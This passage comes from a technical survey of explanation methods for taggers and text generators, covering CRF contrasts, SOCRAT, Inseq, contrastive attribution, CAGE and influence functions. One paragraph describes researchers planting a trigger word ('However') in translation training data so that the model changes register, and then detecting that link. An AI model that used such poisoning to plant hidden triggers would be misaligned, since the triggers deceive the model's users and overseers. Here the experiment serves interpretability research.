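Two terms do add up if the second takes the first tag as given. For "United", the probability of ORG is 0.982 if the previous tag is ORG, and the probability of LOC is 0.5 if it is LOC. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.675, which comes entirely from "United" and the transitions. Adding it to the 0.325 for "Manchester" gives 1, and "United" gets 1.325 + 0.675 = 2.

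If a tagger picks each tag independently, the log-odds of neighbouring tags can be added. The entity taggers in *DocXEval* work this way, but the paper explains probabilities, and adding the explanations of individual probabilities would not explain their product. With a CRF, one run on an altered input gives the score of any tag sequence the user wants to compare, so the same run can be used for several contrasts.

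### Span classifiers and nested names

A span classifier gives "Manchester United" its own score, so a user can ask why it labelled that span ORG rather than "no entity". A user can also ask why the model missed a name, because the span has a score even when the model outputs no entity for it.

A boundary error, however, involves two spans. Suppose that "Manchester" scores 2 for ORG and 1 for "no entity", while "Manchester United" scores 1 for ORG and 1.5 for "no entity", so the model outputs only the short name. If the model scores the spans independently, the log-odds of outputting only the short name rather than only the long one are (2 − 1) + (1.5 − 1) = 1.5. The two differences can be added because each span has its own softmax and both normalising sums cancel.

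This simple relation does not hold when a system has rules for overlapping names. If the long span's ORG score rose to 3, a rule like the CLaC system's would drop the short name, even though the short name's scores had not changed. The user would then need to explain why the long span scored higher for ORG than for "no entity", since that caused the rule to apply.

Some models instead predict where a span starts and ends. The question-answering models in *DocXEval* predict the start and end of an answer, and each position is a separate target, so a user can ask about one without the other. If the model chooses the two positions independently, the log-probability of the span is the sum of their log-probabilities, so explanations of these log-probabilities can be added.

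In a nested-entity model, overlapping names can both be correct. "University of Manchester" is an organisation, and the "Manchester" inside it is a location. Contrasting the two labels would make no sense, because the model can assign both. An explanation should contrast each span's label with "no entity" instead. A single BIO sequence has only one tag per word, so it cannot represent both names.

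Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations*, build the explanation into a span classifier. Their model labels a span by its similarity to spans in the training set, so the user can see how much each training span contributed to the label. They report that this did not reduce NER performance.

### SOCRAT: groups of inputs and outputs

Since the relevant parts of the output are not always known in advance, some methods look for them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, propose SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer), which needs only the ability to run the model. It returns groups of input and output tokens that belong together, in three steps:

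1. It creates variations of the input sentence with a variational autoencoder. This network encodes a sentence as a probability distribution over vectors, draws vectors from it and decodes them into new sentences. Small variations of "Students said they looked forward to his class" end in "his history" or "his period". With more randomness, the sentences become less similar and often ungrammatical.
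2. It runs the model on every variation. For each original output token, it fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the token appears again, given which of the original input words are still there. The regression is Bayesian, so each coefficient θᵢⱼ, for the effect of input word i on output token j, comes with a measure of uncertainty.
3. It draws a graph with the coefficients as links between input and output tokens, and divides the graph into groups so that the links it cuts have the lowest total weight. The uncertainty enters here too, since the division has to work well even if some weights are off. Groups with the weakest links to the rest come first in the explanation.

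In one test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a pronunciation dictionary as the model and checked the links SOCRAT found between letters and sounds against 100 entries they had aligned by hand. Its error rate was only ten percentage points above that of an alignment system trained on the whole dictionary. For English–German translation, they compared SOCRAT's groups with a neural model's attention and found a similar overall structure, though this is weaker evidence, given the doubts about attention. When a simple dialogue model answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know", they found that mainly "What" and "you" had influenced the reply.

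In the most convincing test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted an error in the training data. They added "However" to the start of the English translations of about 6,000 informal French sentences, then mixed these pairs with a million pairs without that word. A translation model trained on these data used the informal "tu" for a sentence beginning with "However", and SOCRAT linked the two words. When they removed "However", the model switched to the formal register, which confirmed the link.

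They did not test SOCRAT on a tagger, and it would need some changes. The regression in step 2 asks whether an output token appears anywhere in the new output. B-ORG appears twice in the tags of "Manchester United beat Arsenal in London", so its presence would not show which name had kept its tag. Pairing each tag with its word would fix this, but only if the autoencoder did not replace the name.

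SOCRAT's regressions would include the effect of "United" on the tag of "Manchester" through the transitions, because the whole tagger runs each time. But they model each output token separately, so the two ORG tags would be grouped together only if they depended on the same words. The explanation would not show whether the words had acted through the encoder or the CRF. The method also has trouble separating the effects of words that the autoencoder usually removes together.

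### A CRF as the explanation

In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) build the explanation into the model instead of explaining a finished one. Each prediction comes from a simple model that also serves as the explanation for that prediction. A neural encoder reads one part of the input, the context c, and outputs the simple model's parameters θ. The simple model then makes the prediction from a set of attributes x that people can understand. The encoder usually builds θ as a weighted mixture of a few stored parameter sets, which keeps the explanations comparable across inputs.

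For structured outputs, the simple model is a CRF. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested this on predicting how long patients would survive. They divided time into intervals, with an output of 0 for each interval before death and 1 from death onwards. The score of a sequence is

s(x, y) = Σₜ yₜ (x · θₜ) + Σₜ ω(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

The first sum corresponds to the emission scores, and ω is the transition score. A transition score of minus infinity forbids a switch from 1 back to 0, just as a strict tagger could forbid I-ORG after O.

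The time of death is thus a boundary in a sequence, and the contrast from the start of this section applies. If the network predicts death in week 10 instead of week 12, the two sequences differ only in weeks 10 and 11. Their scores differ by x · θ₁₀ + x · θ₁₁, plus any difference in the transitions. Each dot product sums the patient's attributes, such as whether the patient has cancer, multiplied by their weights for that week.

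The table compares three kinds of CRF on two sets of hospital data. The plain CRF uses the attributes directly, while the neural CRF uses an encoder's hidden features, as most neural taggers with a CRF do. Accuracy refers to predictions of whether a patient was still alive when half or three quarters of all patients had left the study.

| Data | Model | Accuracy at half | Accuracy at three quarters | Relative error in time of death |
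|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT2 | Plain CRF | 89.3% | 79.2% | 0.59 |
| SUPPORT2 | Neural CRF | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.62 |
| SUPPORT2 | Contextual explanation network | 90.8% | 81.9% | 0.56 |
| PhysioNet | Plain CRF | 85.1% | 65.6% | 0.14 |
| PhysioNet | Neural CRF | 86.3% | 68.1% | 0.11 |
| PhysioNet | Contextual explanation network | 87.5% | 70.1% | 0.09 |

The contextual explanation network did best on all of these measures, although the neural CRF was more accurate at an earlier point on SUPPORT2 (87.7% against 85.5%). Charts of the explanations' weights over time also led the researchers to a flaw in the data, a variable that recorded whether the patient had died in hospital, which they removed.

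But a prediction can pass through the simple model without depending on the attributes. If the context alone predicts the output well, the encoder can learn one set of weights θ for each answer, and the weights then mean little. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this failure and propose a training penalty that makes it harder to guess the answer from the weights alone. On SUPPORT2, the context and the attributes were the same 50 variables. Such overlap can cause the failure, and high accuracy does not rule it out. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also acknowledge that the encoder's choice of weights remains unexplained.

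They did not build a tagger. A tagger based on this method would need readable attributes for each word, such as whether it starts with a capital letter or appears in a list of clubs. The encoder would process the sentence and compute a weight for each attribute at each word. Developers would have to train this tagger from scratch, so the method cannot explain a tagger already in use.

### SOInter: effects through other outputs

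SOInter, the method that trains a second network to select input features for one chosen output, was designed for influence that passes through other outputs. Seyyedsalehi and colleagues tested it on artificial data that make such influence easy to see. One of their models has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, which are each 0 or 1, and picks the pair with the lowest energy:

E = (x₁y₁ + x₄)(1 − y₂) + (x₂(1 − y₁) + x₃)y₂

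The features x₃ and x₄ never multiply y₁, but they can still change it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both −1 and x₄ is 0. If x₃ is 1, the lowest energy is −1, with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. If x₃ falls to −1, the lowest energy is −2, with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1. So x₃ changes y₁ by changing y₂, much as "United" changes the tag of "Manchester" in a CRF.

On these data and a second artificial set with four outputs, SOInter was better overall at finding the four relevant features than LIME, SHAP and another method that trains a network to select features. The comparison may favour SOInter, because the model being explained and the network SOInter uses to learn energies were of closely related types. It also doesn't show that LIME and SHAP miss indirect effects. Both run the complete model on altered inputs, so they detect a change in y₁ even if the effect passed through y₂.

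Seyyedsalehi and colleagues also applied SOInter to two models that are not sequence taggers, one that assigns topic tags to whole texts and one that outlines horses in small images. Their formulation trains a separate selection network for each output. This works when output 7 always means the same topic, but in a tagger, output 7 is the tag of the seventh word in any sentence. A version for tagging would need one network that takes the word's position as an input. The user must also fix the number of selected features in advance, although the tag of "Manchester" may depend on one other word in one sentence and on four in another.

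FRIC (Li et al., 2025) is a framework for span-level tasks that masks parts of the input and has been applied to biomedical NER. It is closer to the problem of explaining entity errors than SOCRAT, contextual explanation networks or SOInter, whose published experiments include no taggers.

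## How is generated text traced back to its input?

Unlike a tag in a CRF, each generated token depends only on the tokens before it. A program can therefore explain the tokens in order, treating everything before each one as its input.

### A column of scores for each token

Inseq, the toolkit for generation models, works in four steps:

1. It generates a text, or takes one that the user supplies.
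2. For each output token, it runs the model on the input and the earlier output tokens. It then computes an attribution target, by default the token's probability.
3. It attributes this target to the source tokens and to the earlier output tokens.
4. It stores the scores as one column of a matrix.

Some models, including many translation models, process the source with one network and generate the output with another. For these models, step 3 covers the earlier output tokens only if the user requests them. Other language models process the prompt and the output as one text, so Inseq always includes both.

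For the Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job", Sarti and colleagues computed such a matrix with input times gradient. These are its columns for the first four Dutch words:

| Input token | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| teacher | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| loses | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| her | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
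| job | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| De | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| leraar | | | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| verliest | | | | 0.18 |

For the wrong pronoun "zijn" (his), "teacher" scores only 0.03, while the Dutch words "verliest" (loses) and "leraar" (male teacher) score 0.18 and 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a strong prior for masculine forms may have caused the error. The highest score, 0.21, is for "her", which should make "zijn" less likely. That score may well reflect a negative effect, because they merged the scores with the L2 norm, which removes the signs.

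By default, Inseq also scales each column so that its scores add up to 1. (The columns above add up to less, presumably because the table omits special tokens.) This scaling makes it easy to compare the inputs of one output token, but not to compare output tokens with each other, because a token the model would have written after almost any input gets the same total as one that depended heavily on the source.

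### Step scores and imposed texts

Inseq can also report step scores for each output token. The token's probability shows how strongly the model favoured it. Entropy, −Σ p ln p over the whole vocabulary, shows how widely the model spread its probability. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when a single rival has the rest and 3.80 when 500 rivals have 0.001 each. In the first case, the user has an obvious rival to ask about. Entropy can also be the attribution target, in which case the attribution scores show which words made the model more or less certain.

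Users can give Inseq a text that the model did not write, for instance to see what would have supported the correct translation. Inseq then skips generation and computes the probability of each supplied token, given the ones before it. Sarti and colleagues used this to replace "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" in the Dutch sentence. The probability of the correct pronoun "haar" (her) rose by 0.20, and the noun's score for that pronoun rose by 0.18.

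The model may behave unusually after imposed words that it would rarely have chosen. "Leerkracht" had a probability of about 0.05, which is 0.23 lower than that of "leraar", so the scores for "haar" describe a continuation that the model would seldom reach by itself. Sarti and colleagues warn about imposed texts that differ greatly from a model's own output. Step scores help here because a very low probability for an imposed token is a reason to distrust the columns after it.

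### The cost of a matrix

Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 gradient evaluations for each output token, or 5,000 for an output of 100 tokens, compared with 100 for the plain gradient. Sarti and colleagues set 300 steps in their example code, which would raise the total to 30,000.

With occlusion, the number of runs grows with the number of tokens hidden. Each run covers every output token, because a transformer can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed text at once. Hiding each of 200 prompt tokens in turn therefore takes 200 runs, plus one with the full prompt. Scoring the earlier output tokens as well adds 99 runs for a 100-token output.

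Explaining less of the text is often the easiest way to reduce computation. Inseq lets users choose a start and an end position, so they can explain a single pronoun with 50 gradient evaluations. Explaining a single score for the whole answer also takes 50, but it doesn't show which input words mattered for which output tokens.

### Why "she" rather than "he"?

A word's probability depends on grammar, meaning and style at once, and an explanation of that probability alone mixes them. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the output, here "from". That word explains why the next word had to end in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

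Yin and Neubig therefore attribute to the input words the difference between the model's outputs for the chosen word and for a rival, which they call the foil. This is the same kind of contrast as ORG against LOC in a tagger. The word "dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" becomes important when it is "walking".

Suppose that a model continues "Anna lost the match because" with "she", and that the words contribute these invented amounts to the logits of two pronouns:

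| Word | "she" | "he" | "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| lost | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| the | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| match | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| because | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

An explanation of "she" alone ranks "because" first, since a pronoun often follows it. When the explanation contrasts "she" with "he", "because" no longer contributes and "Anna" accounts for the choice. The contributions sum to 1.6, which is the log-odds of "she" over "he", so "she" is about five times as probable.

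This cancellation works with logits but not with probabilities, which Inseq's documentation uses in its ready-made contrast. Suppose that "she" has a probability of 0.5 and "he" 0.1, and that both fall to a tenth of that without "because". The difference falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so occlusion gives "because" a score of 0.36, although the word favours neither pronoun. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists the difference in logits as another option.

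The result also depends on whether the gradients are subtracted before or after they are turned into scores. Suppose the gradient at "Anna" is (3, 0) for "she" and (0, 3) for "he". Yin and Neubig subtract the gradients first and then add up the absolute values, which gives 6. Computing a score from each gradient first and then subtracting gives 3 − 3 = 0. Inseq's function for comparing a pair of attribution matrices subtracts finished scores, so it can miss a difference that contrastive attribution would show.

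To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, as "Katherine" determines "herself". They ranked the input words by score and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the decisive word, so a value of 1 means that it always came first. These are some of the results for GPT-2:

| Decision | Random scores | Input times gradient, plain | Input times gradient, contrastive | Erasure, plain | Erasure, contrastive |
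|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Katherine can't help herself" | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| "Craig explored that grocery store" | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| "Tracy praises those lucky guys" | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |

Contrastive versions were better overall but worse in the second row, where the decisive word was on average right next to the word it determined. Plain input times gradient tends to rank the last word first regardless, so its near-perfect result there may have little to do with the grammar. Yin and Neubig found that contrasts helped most when the evidence was further away. Their test also assumes that GPT-2 relied on the word a grammarian would call decisive.

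Ten graduate students then tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with input times gradient, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement is statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

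In translation, explaining why a model produced one word instead of another can reveal the influence of words it has already written. When a model translated "your" as the formal French "votre", an explanation of "votre" alone highlighted only English words. An explanation of why the model produced "votre" instead of the informal "ton" also highlighted the earlier French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which had already set the formal tone.

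A contrast is hardest to define when the tokenizer splits the two words into different pieces. Inseq's documentation gives the example of "helpless", which might become "hel" and "pless", while "helpful" becomes "hel", "pf" and "ul". Both words start with "hel", so the contrast has to start at the second piece, and neither "pless" nor "pf" is a word. The documentation calls such cases an open research question. Inseq's 2024 release can align contrasting texts of different lengths, but the user has to decide whether the aligned pieces are worth comparing.

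### What Inseq's case studies found

Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") and used a model to translate the results into English. Only 5 of the 49 translations used "she", and none used a gender-neutral form.

They then tested whether the model relied more on occupations that were strongly associated with one gender. For each translation, they computed the score of the Turkish occupation word for the English pronoun. They compared these scores with how far the share of women in the occupation was from 50% in US labour statistics. They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way in two rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways.

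| Number computed for the pronoun | Correlation with gender imbalance |
|---|---|
| Occupation score, plain gradient | 0.25 (significant) |
| Occupation score, input times gradient | 0.22 (significant) |
| Occupation score, integrated gradients | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Probability of the pronoun | 0.01 (not significant) |

Without ties, a τ of 0.25 means that the two rankings agree on 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Sarti and colleagues see the two significant results as support for the idea that stereotyped occupations matter more to the model. The support is modest because the integrated gradients results do not confirm it. The scores also have no sign, so a high score could mean that the word pushed the model towards either "he" or "she".

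In a second comparison, they imposed both "She is a ..." and "He is a ..." and subtracted one result from the other. The probability advantage of "he" over "she" was smaller for occupations in which more women worked (τ = −0.44). The differences in the occupation scores no longer correlated significantly with the statistics for any method. The clearest evidence of bias therefore came from comparing two probabilities, which requires no attribution. Attribution was meant to show which word carried the bias, but the two comparisons disagree on that.

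Sarti and colleagues also used contrasts to find where GPT-2 stores facts. For 1,000 statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they contrasted the right answer, Paris, with a wrong one, such as Rome. They traced the difference back to each of the model's 48 layers, rather than to the input words, and multiplied the gradient by the layer's activations. The results closely matched those of Meng and colleagues, who had damaged the representation of the subject and then restored parts of the network to see which ones brought back the answer. The contrast needs only one run forwards and one backwards, but it estimates each part's effect rather than measuring it by changing the model.

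### Finding the words that depend on context

In a long text, a user may not know which output tokens are worth explaining. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, propose a method called PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), which finds these tokens first. It has two stages:

1. The model translates a sentence with the preceding sentences as context. PECoRe then imposes the same translation on the model without the context and compares the two probability distributions at every token. It marks the tokens with unusually large differences as context-sensitive.
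2. For each marked token, it contrasts the model's prediction with context against its prediction without context. It attributes the difference to the words of the context and keeps the words with the highest scores.

One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability with context and q is its probability without. It is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities. In one example, the model generates "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?") with the feminine "elles", but would produce the masculine "ils" without the context. If "elles" had a probability of 0.8 with context and 0.3 without, and "ils" had the remaining probability in each case, the divergence would be 0.53.

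A model can translate correctly without using the context. On 250 film dialogues with ambiguous pronouns, the larger of two bilingual models chose the right pronoun in 83% of cases. In 58% of all cases, it was right with the context but wrong without it. In the other 25%, it was right even without the context, where a default such as choosing the masculine was enough to get the pronoun right.

Sarti and colleagues compared PECoRe's choices with human annotations, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The divergence found context-sensitive tokens as well as or better than measures based only on the chosen token's probability. In the second stage, contrastive gradients were the most robust method, but their quality varied greatly between sentences. Results also dropped when the second stage started from tokens PECoRe had found instead of tokens people had marked.

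PECoRe also found errors that nobody had thought to look for. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", which PECoRe traced to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. Another model used the feminine "elles" for a king and a princess because the context mentioned a crowd of market women.

Inseq added a command for PECoRe in 2024. In their paper on that release, Sarti and colleagues applied the command to a language model that was given Wikipedia passages to help it answer a question. The passages had little influence on the answer, which suggested that the model had memorised it. When they removed the passages to check, the model still answered correctly. The names of other Hawaiian islands in the passages did influence an extra remark about the islands' population.

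### Influence that passes through earlier tokens

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares the input words behind a model's answer with those behind the model's own explanation of that answer. Its attribution target is the summed log-probability of the whole answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. The model's answer and explanation therefore often depended on different words, but the size of the mismatch varied greatly with the attribution method.

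Both the sum and the matrix keep the output text fixed, which creates a problem similar to the one with a tag's probability given the other tags. If a prompt word influenced an early output token, and that token influenced a later one, the prompt word's direct score for the later token leaves out this indirect influence. In the Dutch translation, "teacher" gets 0.03 for "zijn", but it also helped produce "leraar", which gets 0.13 for "zijn".

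Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the indirect routes. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), treats tokens as points in a graph and scores as links between them. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each generated token to add up to 1. With these scores in a matrix A, whose rows are the tokens that receive influence, the total influence is

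Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix I is the identity matrix. The first term contains the direct links, the second contains the routes through one intermediate token, and so on. A token can only influence later tokens, so the series is finite. CAGE then reports the scores of only the prompt tokens.

We can apply this to the Dutch matrix after scaling its columns to 1. "Leraar" then supplies 0.16 of the influence on "zijn", and "teacher" supplies 0.26 of the influence on "leraar", so this route alone adds 0.16 × 0.26 = 0.04 to the score of "teacher". All routes together give:

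| Source word | Share of direct influence on "zijn" | Share with indirect routes |
|---|---|---|
| The | 7% | 10% |
| teacher | 7% | 14% |
| loses | 16% | 21% |
| her | 48% | 35% |
| job | 23% | 20% |

The share of "teacher" doubles. But the scores are still unsigned, so the 35% for "her" does not mean the word supported "zijn".

The multiplication is also a strong simplification. The score of "teacher" for "leraar" measures a change in the probability of "leraar", while the score of "leraar" for "zijn" measures the effect of having "leraar" in the text. If "teacher" had raised the probability of "leraar" from 0.90 to 0.95, the model would probably have written "leraar" anyway, so the indirect route would have changed nothing. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's computation. They discard negative scores because passing them along the graph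 makes the results unstable, but this also removes any evidence against a token.

CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with whole sentences as the units of attribution. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems that had irrelevant sentences between the relevant ones. Each method was scored by the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than summed direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%.

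The results behind that average differed widely by method. Gains ranged from 53% to 134% with two methods that replace parts of the input, while results with integrated gradients ranged from a loss of 6% to a gain of 15%. Evenly spread scores also do better on this measure, and adding up many routes tends to spread them, so some of the gain might not reflect better explanations. A second test avoids this problem by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and checking how quickly the original output becomes improbable. CAGE won all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average gains of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

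### Long answers and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often at length. A text of 2,000 tokens has almost two million pairs of earlier and later tokens, but the same text divided into 100 sentences has only 4,950 pairs. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses reasoning by sentence. It reports that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those in which the model plans or returns to an earlier step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into units and estimates how much each one affects the log-probability of later units. Its method, AttriCoT, needs a number of runs proportional to the number of units rather than pairs. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT was more faithful than the alternatives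 in tests that altered the text.

Like CAGE, other methods trace influence back to the prompt. According to *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026), *FlashTrace* (Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a span of the output and works back through the reasoning to the source. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that take images as well as text, and combines the input's direct contributions with those that pass through the reasoning.

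*DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the signs that CAGE discards, so a misleading sentence in the prompt can get a negative contribution. It replaces all the prompt tokens of interest with end-of-sequence tokens, measures how much the score of a fixed output span changes, and divides the whole change among the replaced tokens. The result depends on the choice of span. If the span contains only the final answer, the reasoning stays in place when the prompt tokens are replaced, and the model may be able to copy the answer from its last reasoning step, making the prompt seem almost irrelevant. If the span covers the whole response, the target also includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning.

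*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the response's probability given the full prompt with its probability when one position could hold any token in the vocabulary. This avoids prompts with gaps. As with infilling, a prompt word that is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt may get a low score, even if the model relied on it.

### When the generated text is a list of tags

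Language models used for NER write the names and their types as text, often in a structured format such as JSON. For the sentence about Manchester United, the first entry might be `{"text": "Manchester United", "type": "ORG"}`. Most of these tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names, which the model writes with near certainty. Each kind of tagging error depends on a different token:

| Question | Where the model decides | Contrast |
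|---|---|---|
| Why ORG and not LOC? | First token at which the two labels differ | ORG against LOC |
| Why does the name end early? | Token after "Manchester" | Closing quotation mark against "United" |
| Why is the name missing? | Token that closes the list | Closing bracket against the start of another entry |

The third contrast is the least precise because the start of another entry doesn't specify which name would follow, and the model could have listed the names in any order. To ask about one missing name, the user has to supply a complete alternative list that contains it and compare the log-probabilities of the two lists.

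The order of the fields affects what an explanation of the type token shows. If the type comes first, as in `{"type": "ORG", "text": "Manchester United"}`, the model writes ORG before the entity's name. Contrasting ORG with LOC at that point may then show why the model listed a club before London, rather than why it classified Manchester United as an organization. Putting the name first avoids this ambiguity.

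Earlier entries also become input for later ones. If the model has labelled "Manchester United" as LOC, it may be more likely to give "Arsenal" the same label. So an explanation of the second label should include scores for the first entry, just as the explanation of "zijn" included a score for "leraar". If the model reasons before it writes the list, the label may repeat a conclusion from the reasoning. A direct explanation would highlight that conclusion, and the user would need an indirect method to trace it back to the sentence.

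Format tokens can dominate a target that sums log-probabilities over the whole output. Suppose removing "Answer in JSON" from the prompt lowers the probability of the opening bracket from 0.999 to 0.001, while removing "United" lowers the probability of ORG from 0.8 to 0.4. The log-probabilities fall by 6.9 and 0.7, so the instruction seems ten times as important as the word that determined the label. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting tokens from the input attribution scores, but its target sums over every output token. For tagging, it is better to sum over only the tokens that express the decision, such as ORG.

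Some systems prevent invalid output by allowing only valid labels at the type position and rescaling their probabilities. Rescaling multiplies these probabilities by the same factor, so the log-odds between two valid labels stay the same, but the probability of a single label can change a great deal. For example, if the model gives ORG 0.3, LOC 0.1 and the rest to invalid words, rescaling raises ORG to 0.75.

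There is much less evidence on how well attribution works for tags generated as text than for translation or reasoning. Walker and Ewetz tested lists of facts, arithmetic and question answering, and Yin and Neubig tested grammatical choices. *DynamicNER* and *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* studied models that classify or write entities, but the results described earlier cover accuracy, not which input words led to each label. Developers can run a simple check by requesting the same tags in two formats and comparing which words favor ORG over LOC in each. If the labels stay the same but the ranking of the words in the sentence changes, the explanation depends partly on the format.

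## Which training examples led to a tag or a generated text?

To correct an error such as the LOC tags on "Manchester United" in the training data, a user needs to find the examples that caused it. The user could remove one example, retrain the tagger and check whether the tag changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. Jain and colleagues needed 45 minutes to train their tagger on the CoNLL-2003 news data, so retraining it without each of the 879 training documents in turn would take almost four weeks on the same processor. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each example.

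### From removing an example to an influence function

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise L(D, θ), the average loss over the N examples in the training set D. For a tagger, the loss of an example is the negative log-probability of its annotated tags. Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to machine learning in 2017. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give one training example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(D, θ) + εL(z, θ). Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N.
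2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy ∇L(D, θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. If ε is small, the parameters move only a short distance δ from θ̂. The gradient of L(D, θ) was zero at θ̂, and after the move it is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Then Hδ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. The loss on a test example z′ changes by about its gradient times δ. With ε = −1/N, this gives the influence of z on z′:

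I(z, z′) = (1/N) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here, a positive score means that removing the training example would raise the loss on the test example, so the training example supports the test tags. A negative score means it opposes them. Papers differ on the sign because some report the effect of removing an example and others report the effect of giving it more weight. Jain and colleagues use removal for their exact scores and extra weight for their approximate scores, so the same annotation gets opposite signs.

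The sign of a score also depends on which tags are used to compute the test loss. Jain and colleagues use the correct tags. Mislabelled training sentences that led to an error make those tags less likely, so a user can look for them among the most negative scores.

A tagger with a single parameter is enough to check the formula. Suppose the parameter is the log-odds of ORG over LOC for a city name inside a club's name, and the training data contain ten such names, four annotated as ORG and six as LOC. The trained tagger gives ORG a probability of 0.4, so it wrongly labels "Manchester" as LOC. The gradient of the loss is −0.6 for a name labeled ORG and 0.4 for one labeled LOC, and the Hessian is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The influence of one LOC name on the correct tag is therefore (1/10) × (−0.6 × 0.4) / 0.24 = −0.1.

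| Training name to remove | Estimated change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One annotated as LOC | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| One annotated as ORG | +0.150 | +0.182 |

The estimates are close, but removing any one LOC name raises the probability of ORG only to 4/9, so the tagger still outputs LOC. To correct the tag, the user would have to remove three LOC names or relabel two. When many annotations contribute to an error, each may have a small score, so the user should look for a pattern among the highest-ranked examples instead of a single cause.

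The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually don't meet this assumption. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, in which case the Hessian has no suitable inverse. The standard corrections make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Even the exact effect of removing an example can vary from one training run to the next, because training involves random choices.

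### Segment influence

A single influence score for a whole football report combines the effects of all its tags. Jain and colleagues therefore measure segment influence, which is how much the annotations on part of a training sentence affect the tags on part of a test sentence.

Deleting the words would change the sentence, so the method keeps them and treats their tags as unknown. The tagger trains on the marginal probability of the remaining tags, which sums over all possible values of the unknown tags.

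The two-word tagger from earlier sections shows what it does to the loss. Suppose that "Manchester United" is a training sentence annotated as ORG-ORG, to which the tagger gives a probability of 0.570. The loss is −ln 0.570 = 0.562. If the annotation on "Manchester" is missing, the tagger only has to put ORG on "United". It does so in two sequences, ORG-ORG and LOC-ORG, whose probabilities add up to 0.780, so the loss is 0.249. The difference of 0.313 is −ln 0.731, and 0.731 is the probability of ORG on "Manchester" given ORG on "United". Jain and colleagues call this difference the conditional loss of the segment, written CL below:

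loss of the remaining tags = loss of all the tags − conditional loss of the segment

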